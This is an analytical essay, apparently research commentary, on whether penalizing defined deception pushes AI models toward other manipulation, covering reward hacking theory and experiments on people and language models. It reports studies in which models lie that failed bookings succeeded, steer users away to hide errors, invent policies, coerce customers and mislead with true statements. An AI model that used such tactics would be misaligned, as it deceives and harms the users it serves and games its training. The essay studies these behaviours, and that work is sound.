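Pressure scores higher than honesty under the proxy but not under the true reward, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. The penalty has slightly lowered the true reward, because the signaller has moved from a policy worth 2.7 to one worth 2.65.

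The theorem does not establish the substitution argument. It shows that there are two policies that an imperfect reward ranks in the wrong order, not that training will move from one to the other, and Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. It also applies to almost any imperfect reward, including one that penalizes every form of manipulation but sets one penalty slightly too low. It therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety but shows nothing specific about pressure.

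*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a less strict definition by Laidlaw and others that fits the argument better. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. With honesty as the reference policy, the war game's proxy is hackable, because its best policy earns a true reward of 2.65 and honesty earns 2.8. The proxy and the true reward agree on everything an honest signaller does, so a developer who tested the penalty only on honest behaviour would find nothing wrong with it.

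Some results also predict where the harm will fall. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) considers a proxy that includes only some of the things people care about, and proves that if optimization converges, it drives everything the proxy omits to its minimum. Skalse and colleagues point out that this work assumes each further gain matters less and takes more resources.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of workers who neglect whatever their employer can't measure. In their version, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and they prove that it puts too little into the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

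Suppose sales, honesty and respect for the buyer's wishes matter equally, but training rewards only sales. In one simple version of the model, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the agent gives equal weight to its reward and to what matters. It then spends 67 percent of its effort on sales and 17 percent on each of the others. If training starts to reward honesty as much as sales, the shares become 44 percent each for sales and honesty and 11 percent for respect. Effort on respect falls by a third even though the reward for it hasn't changed. This resembles substitution, but it depends on the total effort being fixed. Checking facts uses some of that effort, but a seller can refrain from a guilt trip without using any.

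### Removing the incentive

The argument assumes that training rewards the agent for influencing the person, so it doesn't apply if that reward is removed. If the designer of the extended war game cuts the path from the signaller's decision to the target's, pressure lowers the signaller's payoff by 0.5 without changing the target's decision, and the weak signaller does best by retreating. This works even if the designer didn't anticipate pressure, which is a large advantage over a penalty.

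Penalizing deception can also reduce useful communication, as in Sahbane and colleagues' betting game, where the target had to guess. Dropping the reward for results and keeping only the penalty doesn't solve this. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties combined with outcome rewards, found that training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid a penalty by doing nothing useful.

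The cut must also cover every path from the signaller's action to the target's decision. Suppose the action affects the decision through both the target's beliefs and its fear, but the designer has considered only beliefs. Training then gives the target the beliefs it would have had if the signaller had been honest, but its fear still responds to what the signaller does.

| Weak signaller's action | Penalty only, no cut | All influence cut | Only the path through belief cut |
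|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 − λ | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Retreat | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the cut, bluffing no longer works, but pressure yields as much utility as before. A directed path still runs from the signaller's action, through fear and the target's decision, to the signaller's utility, so a control incentive remains possible. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide the world into variables in real settings.

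Pressure would not return under a baseline that gave the target, during training, the beliefs it would have with no signal at all. Because most signallers are strong, the target would never attack, and a weak signaller could retreat safely. The weak signaller would learn to be honest, but only by training against a target more trusting than the real one.

### Penalizing more kinds of influence

A developer who can't remove the incentive can extend the penalty to pressure. In the war game, penalizing bluffing and pressure by more than 1 each makes the honest policy optimal. This addresses the premise that the penalty affects only defined deception, but it requires someone to have thought of pressure. In a conversation, someone would also have to think of flattery, false urgency, and other tactics not yet identified. Arbital instead recommends listing what the AI may do. A seller who could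 only state the five features of a house could not easily manipulate a buyer, but she also couldn't help him work out what he wants.

Penalizing all influence would avoid the need to list forms of manipulation, but it can punish the wrong behaviour. Suppose the developer penalizes the signaller whenever the target decides differently from how it would have decided without a signal. Without a signal, the target never attacks. Bluffing and pressure leave that decision unchanged, so the developer doesn't penalize them. An honest retreat leads the target to attack, so the developer penalizes the honest signaller.

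Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a wider class of objectives. They compare eight ways to train an AI when its users' preferences, beliefs and emotions can change, and find that each either leads to influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One objective requires the AI to let a person's state of mind develop as it would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under that objective is to do nothing.

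Another proposed rule is more permissive. It allows influence if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. An AI could then teach a skill that no version of the person would regret learning. But any one of those sets of preferences can rule out an action, including a set that the AI might create. If an AI could turn a user into a conspiracy theorist, its actions would also have to be at least as good as inaction by the conspiracy theorist's preferences, and in that example only inaction passes.

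Penalizing more forms of influence therefore also reduces useful influence, which may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues still expect acceptable compromises to be possible, since people help one another without a theory of which influence is best.

### Whether the other means pays

Pressure may work too seldom, or lose too much reward, to do better than honesty. If it stops an attack with probability p, its average reward is 2p − c, where c is the reward lost by using it. Honesty earns 1, so when c is 0.5, pressure does better only if it works more than three quarters of the time. A seller's pressure may well work less often than that, because a buyer who resents a guilt trip can walk away.

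Pressure can also depend on lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* classified the methods that customer-service agents used in about 4,000 lies. Among lies to customers who wanted to cancel a subscription, 95 percent involved an invented policy and 90 percent involved coercion, so at least 85 percent involved both. A threat to charge a nonexistent fee works only if the customer believes the fee is real, so a penalty for the lie would also discourage the pressure.

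The same figures show that these models can already use pressure. They don't show how well pressure works on its own, because the researchers classified only lies, and some of those lies came from models instructed to deceive.

Time can make an expensive method worthwhile. Suppose a signaller stays weak for n rounds, and using pressure once frightens the target for good. The signaller earns 2 − c in the first round and 3 in each later one, because it can now retreat safely. Honesty earns 1 per round, so pressure pays if

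c < 2n − 1.

In a single round, the loss of reward must be less than 1, but over ten rounds it can be anything up to 19. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models in which a person can change once and never change back. If the change raises the average reward the AI can get, a sufficiently far-sighted AI has an incentive to cause it, however much reward it loses at first.

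A developer could instead increase the reward for honesty. A weak signaller can get at most 2 by preventing an attack, so a reward of more than 2 for retreating would make retreating better than any method of preventing one, including methods nobody has thought of. However, the developer would have to recognize when retreating is honest, and Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to report nonexistent bugs when the reward for reporting bugs was too high.

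### Whether training finds it

Training can reinforce only what the agent tries. A signaller that never uses pressure never learns that it earns 1.5, so limited exploration may keep it honest. So may KL regularization, under which the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the regularization. Suppose the reference model, when weak, retreats almost always and uses pressure one time in a thousand, and the penalty for bluffing is very large. The best policy then depends heavily on β.

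| β | How often a weak signaller uses pressure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

A developer can therefore prevent the shift without removing the incentive, by accepting a model that stays close to the reference model. This works less well if the reference model already uses pressure often, as a model trained on human writing might. After a developer finds one behaviour the penalty doesn't cover, there may also be others. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model on known exploits in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, and the next policy's exploits were mostly different.

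### Whether honesty generalizes

A model might also generalize from a penalty to behaviour the penalty doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. A robot that could work out what these rules have in common would stop breaking vases of any colour. Similarly, a model penalized for many kinds of lie might learn not to manipulate people at all.

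One commenter on the post points out that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this helps only when the rule the designers want is the simpler one. "Don't manipulate people" isn't obviously simpler than "don't create false beliefs". The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with it.

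Some evidence suggests that honesty is more than a superficial feature of a model's behaviour. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest when they reasoned before answering, and more so the longer they reasoned. Its explanation is that honest answers are stable, whereas small disturbances easily turn deceptive answers into honest ones. But an appeal to fear or guilt can be honest, so a strong tendency to tell the truth may not prevent such appeals.

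The comparison with vases also leaves out the effect of the reward. The robot's designers object each time it breaks a new vase, but a seller who tries a guilt trip gets the full reward for the visit and no penalty. Training therefore reinforces the behaviour she was supposed to generalize away from. *Why "training against scheming" is hard* (2025) compares this pressure to that in a trading firm that holds a workshop on obeying the law but pays bonuses only for profit. Over time, its traders learn to break the law in ways the firm doesn't catch.

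The post's author nevertheless wants developers to train models early against covertly pursuing their own goals, and expects a model that has learned this to explore such behaviour less in later training. If the same is true of manipulation, early honesty training could work by keeping the model from ever trying pressure. It would protect much less once the model had tried pressure and been rewarded for it.

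## Evidence on whether the shift happens

A direct test of substitution would penalize one precisely defined form of deception, keep the agent's reward for influencing the person unchanged, and measure other forms of manipulation separately before and after training. It would also need a comparison agent trained on the same reward without the penalty, because the reward alone can make every kind of manipulation more common.

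Suppose researchers train a model to sell houses, then count how many of its conversations contain a lie and how many contain a guilt trip.

| Seller | Lies | Guilt trips |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% |
| Trained without a penalty | 60% | 20% |
| Trained with a penalty on lies, no substitution | 10% | 20% |
| Trained with a penalty on lies, substitution | 10% | 45% |

In the third row, guilt trips are four times as common as before training, but they are just as common after training without the penalty, so the penalty didn't cause the increase. In the last row, the penalty added 25 percentage points. Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment shows why the comparison with unpenalized training matters. Their model hid nationality in the summary's tone even in the run that accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

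The researchers would have to count guilt trips in all conversations, including those without a lie. Measuring only guilt's share of the seller's manipulation could mislead them. If she used to combine lies with guilt and then stops lying, guilt makes up all of her remaining manipulation, even though she uses it no more than before.

They would also have to catch nearly every lie. Otherwise the seller might learn to tell the lies they miss, as Cundy and Gleave's models did, which would be evasion of the detector rather than substitution.

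No published experiment on a language model seems to meet all of these requirements. One experiment on people does, although its participants switched to another kind of lie rather than to pressure.

### Fining people for lying

In *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017) had people play a game in which a sender may have information that a receiver lacks, and can profit by misleading him. Some senders know nothing, so an informed sender can plausibly claim ignorance. The experimenters varied whether senders could feign ignorance, and whether they paid a fine for lying directly about the information, but they never fined feigned ignorance. They had in mind cases like financial advice, where a regulator can check what an adviser said but can seldom prove what she knew.

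The fine made more senders tell the truth when their only alternative was to lie, but not when they could also feign ignorance. In the second case, direct lies became less common, but senders largely replaced them with false claims of ignorance.

This design tests the shift directly. The fine applied to one form of deception, the profit from misleading the receiver stayed the same, and the researchers counted how often senders used the alternative with and without the fine. The fine was certain, so senders could not escape it by finding undetectable lies. It was also large enough to change their behaviour, as shown by its effect when they had no alternative.

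Khalmetski and colleagues explain the switch by the discomfort people feel when they lie. In their mathematical model, a fine moves people from lying to evasion only if evasion bothers them sufficiently less than a direct lie does. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a direct lie gains a sender 10 but causes her discomfort equal to 6. Pretending not to know gains her 3, and telling the truth gains her nothing.

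| Sender's message | Value without a fine | Value with a fine of 5 for direct lies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lie | 4 | −1 |
| Feigned ignorance, if it costs 6 in discomfort | −3 | −3 |
| Feigned ignorance, if it costs 1 in discomfort | 2 | 2 |
| Truth | 0 | 0 |

A fine for lying can make a person who would otherwise lie become honest, if feigning ignorance would bother her as much as lying. If feigning ignorance would bother her only a little, she does that instead. In a follow-up survey, people did judge direct lies to be more serious than evasive ones.

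A language model's earlier training can have an effect similar to discomfort, even if the model feels none. If that training has made direct lies much rarer than vague answers, KL regularization penalizes the model less for misleading someone with a vague answer than with a direct lie.

The fine in this experiment did not apply to senders who falsely said "I don't know", though a definition that covered false statements about one's own knowledge would include that lie. The result is therefore good evidence that people will move from a lie that costs them money to one that doesn't, but weaker evidence that they would turn to guilt or fear if every false statement carried a fine.

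Khalmetski and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, published by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz in 2009, in which senders could pay to stay silent and receivers could pay to punish them. The option to punish did not increase truth-telling on average, but senders stayed silent somewhat more often. Silence is further removed from lying because it involves no false statement, but the shift towards it was smaller.

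### Vague messages and misleading truths

People also replace lies with vagueness when there is no fine for lying. *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010; journal version 2011) studied pairs of players who could each contribute to a shared project. The project's value was 0, 0.75 or 1.5, and only one player, the leader, knew which. The leader decided whether to contribute and sent the other player, the follower, a message about the value. The follower then decided whether to contribute.

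When the value is 0.75, both players do better if both contribute than if neither does, but each does better still if only the other contributes. A leader who wants the follower to contribute therefore has a reason to hide that the value is 0.75. In one version of the game, the leader had to name a single value. In the other, the leader could also name several values or send a blank message. Each version had 120 rounds in which the value was 0.75.

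| Leader's message when the value was 0.75 | Single values only | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The exact truth | 28% | 28% |
| A false single value | 72% | 32% |
| Several values or a blank message | not available | 40% |

When leaders had the option to be vague, they told fewer than half as many precise lies, but they didn't tell the exact truth any more often. About three quarters of the vague messages were blank or said, truthfully, that the value was either 0.75 or 1.5, so a fact-checker would have reported a large improvement in honesty.

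It is less clear whether the vague messages misled anyone. Leaders usually stated the value exactly when it was 1.5, so an attentive follower could have taken vagueness as a sign that it was lower. But followers seem to have copied the leader's contribution and paid little attention to the message. When the leader had contributed, 87 percent of followers contributed after "1.5", 79 percent after a blank message, 71 percent after "0.75 or 1.5", and 74 percent even after being told plainly that the value was 0.75.

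A sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what her message suggests can try to mislead him by telling the truth. Sutter (2009), in *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!*, asked whether senders in a similar game expected receivers to believe them. He classifies this tactic as deception and found a large amount of it. If the receiver does disbelieve her, the message also counts as deception under the causal-game definition, because she intends his decision and he acts on a false belief that she doesn't hold. An experimenter who counted only true and false messages would record her as honest, and might mistake a switch to this tactic for an increase in honesty.

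These results may not carry over to language models, even where the incentives look the same. People tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, while *Think Before You Lie* found that models given moral dilemmas become more honest when they reason first. A tendency that comes from human discomfort or habits of reasoning could be weaker or reversed in a model.

### Training a chatbot on user ratings

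The closest experiment on a language model is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are small by current standards. The paper used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. After each round, the new model talked to more simulated users and trained on their ratings.

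In one of the four settings, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give a bad rating if the chatbot admits the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead cast doubt on the trip, or acted as though it had not yet tried to book. In the other settings, the model learned to encourage harmful habits, to nudge undecided users toward harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

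Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the total.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the training conversations and discard those it judged harmful, whatever rating the user had given. They tried three versions of this filter: a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. A fourth version used the discarded conversations as examples of what not to do, which makes the filter work more like a penalty.

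These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings. It learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues consider this harder to detect than lying, since a user whose booking doesn't exist will eventually find out.

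This looks much like substitution, except that the fault lay in detection, not in a definition that was too narrow. The users' ratings still rewarded the chatbot for hiding the error, and when the filter removed the obvious way to do so, the chatbot learned another. The filter was supposed to remove all harmful conversations, including ones that steered users away for no good reason, but it failed to detect the steering.

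The steering may also count as deception under the broader causal-game definition. Suppose a user gives up on his trip because of the chatbot's remark about the weather, but would have booked it elsewhere if he had known the tool was broken. He acts as though the tool works, while the chatbot has been told that it doesn't and steers him away so that he won't find out. That can meet all three conditions of the definition. On this reading, the chatbot replaced a lie with a misleading omission, and a penalty based on this definition would cover both if the developer could measure them.

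In two of the other settings, the filter changed the degree of harm more than its kind. It removed much of the problematic material about harmful habits and politics, but the model could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained, without a new tactic.

The experiment also shows that tests for other manipulation could easily miss it. Models that had learned harmful behaviour often scored about as well as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. When only 2 percent of users in the setting about harmful habits would reward bad advice, the model learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. A direct test would therefore have to use conversations like those in training and report results separately for the users most open to manipulation.

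Using a different judge for the final measurement would also help. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to filter the conversations and to classify most of the trained model's behaviour. They asked it about specific behaviour for the classification, which should help, but it could still have missed the same hard-to-recognize tactics both times.

### Lies and misleading truths under ordinary training

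If a model already uses several kinds of manipulation, penalizing one could push it toward the others. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training on human preferences changes the mix of kinds a model uses. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for their truth.

In the researchers' main task, an AI assistant helps a shopper who wants a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or shows neither. They compared Llama models before and after training them for user satisfaction.

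| Llama-3-8b says the product has the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Its information shows that the product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| It has no information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Liang and colleagues also report that paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, increased by 57.8 percent, about the same as the 55.6 percent increase in unsupported claims. They estimated how much each tactic reduced the value of what shoppers chose, holding the other tactics constant. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after, while the loss associated with unsupported claims stayed roughly level, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after.

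A language model labelled the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time. But the raters often disagreed with one another about which replies contained these tactics. Anyone who wants to measure a shift toward misleading truths will face the same problem, since people agree much less readily on whether a true statement is misleading than on whether a statement is false.

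Liang and colleagues did not penalize deception, so they could not observe how a model responds to such a penalty. Their results do support part of the substitution argument, because ordinary training was enough to produce true but misleading statements, and by the end of training these were the most damaging of the tactics measured. A developer who then penalized only false statements would still be rewarding that tactic.

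The same figures also fit a more hopeful prediction, that penalizing lies would reduce misleading truths as well. Lies and misleading truths increased together, perhaps because training weakened the model's general tendency to be accurate. The researchers found that the model's claims came to depend less on its own estimate of what was true, although it could still distinguish true from false. If a single change in the model caused both increases, a penalty on lies might reverse it. Testing the two predictions against each other would require a third version of the model, trained for satisfaction with a penalty on false claims.

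The effects of reasoning before answering are another hint that lying and paltering can change independently. Liang and colleagues found that reasoning consistently increased paltering, by 11.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, whereas *Think Before You Lie* found that it made models more honest. The tasks and models differ, so this isn't evidence that reasoning replaces lies with paltering. But a study that measured only one of these behaviors would miss how reasoning affects the other.

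A study of the game *Among Us* suggests that some models already tend to be vague. In the game, one or more hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players, called crewmates, who discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games in text, then used another model to classify what the players said in meetings.

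| Type of deceptive statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Equivocation (vague or noncommittal) | 91.2% |
| Falsification (stating something false) | 2.2% |
| Concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) | 0.7% |
| Missing or impossible to classify | 6.0% |

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but leaves vague answers untouched or even rewards them. That would be substitution, but their experiment can't show it because they did not compare the model with a version without safety training. The model may instead have learned to speak vaguely from ordinary text. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who have no secret role to hide.

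The percentages also make the categories look more distinct than they are. In one example of equivocation, a player says they were near the storage room but "didn't really see what happened". If the player committed the killing, this is a false claim of ignorance, much like the evasive lies in Khalmetski and colleagues' experiment.

No type of deception reliably predicted who won. If equivocation doesn't help an impostor win, then training the model to win would do little to reinforce it, and a penalty on lies might not make it more common. But equivocation could help even though it didn't predict winning. It was more common in games with more ejections, so players may have used it mostly when they were already in trouble.

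### Results that count against a shift

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* contains the most relevant negative result. Its customer-service agents know that a customer is owed something, such as a refund, but have private instructions to avoid paying. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues in which the agent gave customers what they were owed. On new cases, the share of dialogues with a false claim fell from 51 to 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 18 percentage points for the reduction.

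Invented policies, coercion and omission were still the most common methods in the remaining lies, in about the same proportions as before. Since there were fewer lies overall, fewer must have involved coercion. If the agents had switched from invented policies to coercion, coercion should have appeared in a larger share of the remaining lies.

That is evidence against a shift within deceptive dialogues, but it doesn't cover dialogues without a lie. An agent that wore a customer down without saying anything false would count as an improvement. Besides discouraging lying, the training rewarded the agent for granting the remedy, so the agent no longer gained in training by denying it, even though it was still instructed to. The substitution argument predicts no shift when the reward for influencing the person disappears, so this result doesn't contradict it.

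Another version of the training came closer to a deception penalty. A judge model labelled whether the agent had lied in each dialogue, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent on the dialogues without lies. False claims fell only from 47 to 45 percent, which could easily be chance. Since the training barely reduced lying, there was almost no drop for another tactic to make up for.

With this second version, the share of the agent's lies that succeeded rose from 41 to 76 percent in dialogues where it had no incentive to deceive, a change that wouldn't show up in a count of lies. The share rose to 77 percent when the researchers trained the agent on dialogues with lies instead, so the attempt to make it honest probably wasn't the cause. These percentages are uncertain because agents very rarely lie without an incentive.

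The same benchmark could test whether honesty training shifts agents from lying to silence. For each dialogue it scores, the judge records whether the agent mentioned the remedy the customer was owed. Comparing how often agents mentioned it before and after training, in dialogues with no false claim, would show whether they had stopped lying but still left out the remedy. The paper reports these figures only for dialogues with lies, and only for models without honesty training.

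An instruction to be honest is a much weaker intervention than training. *Trilemma* found slightly fewer false claims and slightly more misdirection with such an instruction. Both changes are in the direction expected under substitution, but with only 100 agents in each version, they neither establish a modest shift nor rule one out. Tang and Khanna's honesty training reduced deception far more, but they tested whether their models still followed other instructions, not whether the models had begun to mislead people with true statements.

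Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors with a penalty on eleven persuasion strategies. The prosecutors gave up coercive strategies, such as threats, more readily than distortions of the facts, which suggests that pressure need not be what remains after such a penalty. If pressure had been the easier way to get a conviction, one might have expected the reverse. But the penalty covered pressure as well as lies, so the prosecutors had no reason to prefer pressure.

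A small change would make that experiment a direct test. The researchers could penalize only the strategies that distort the facts while still counting all eleven strategies. They have already trained prosecutors without a penalty, who can serve as the comparison. If the prosecutors penalized only for distortion used more threats than the unpenalized ones, the penalty would have caused the shift.
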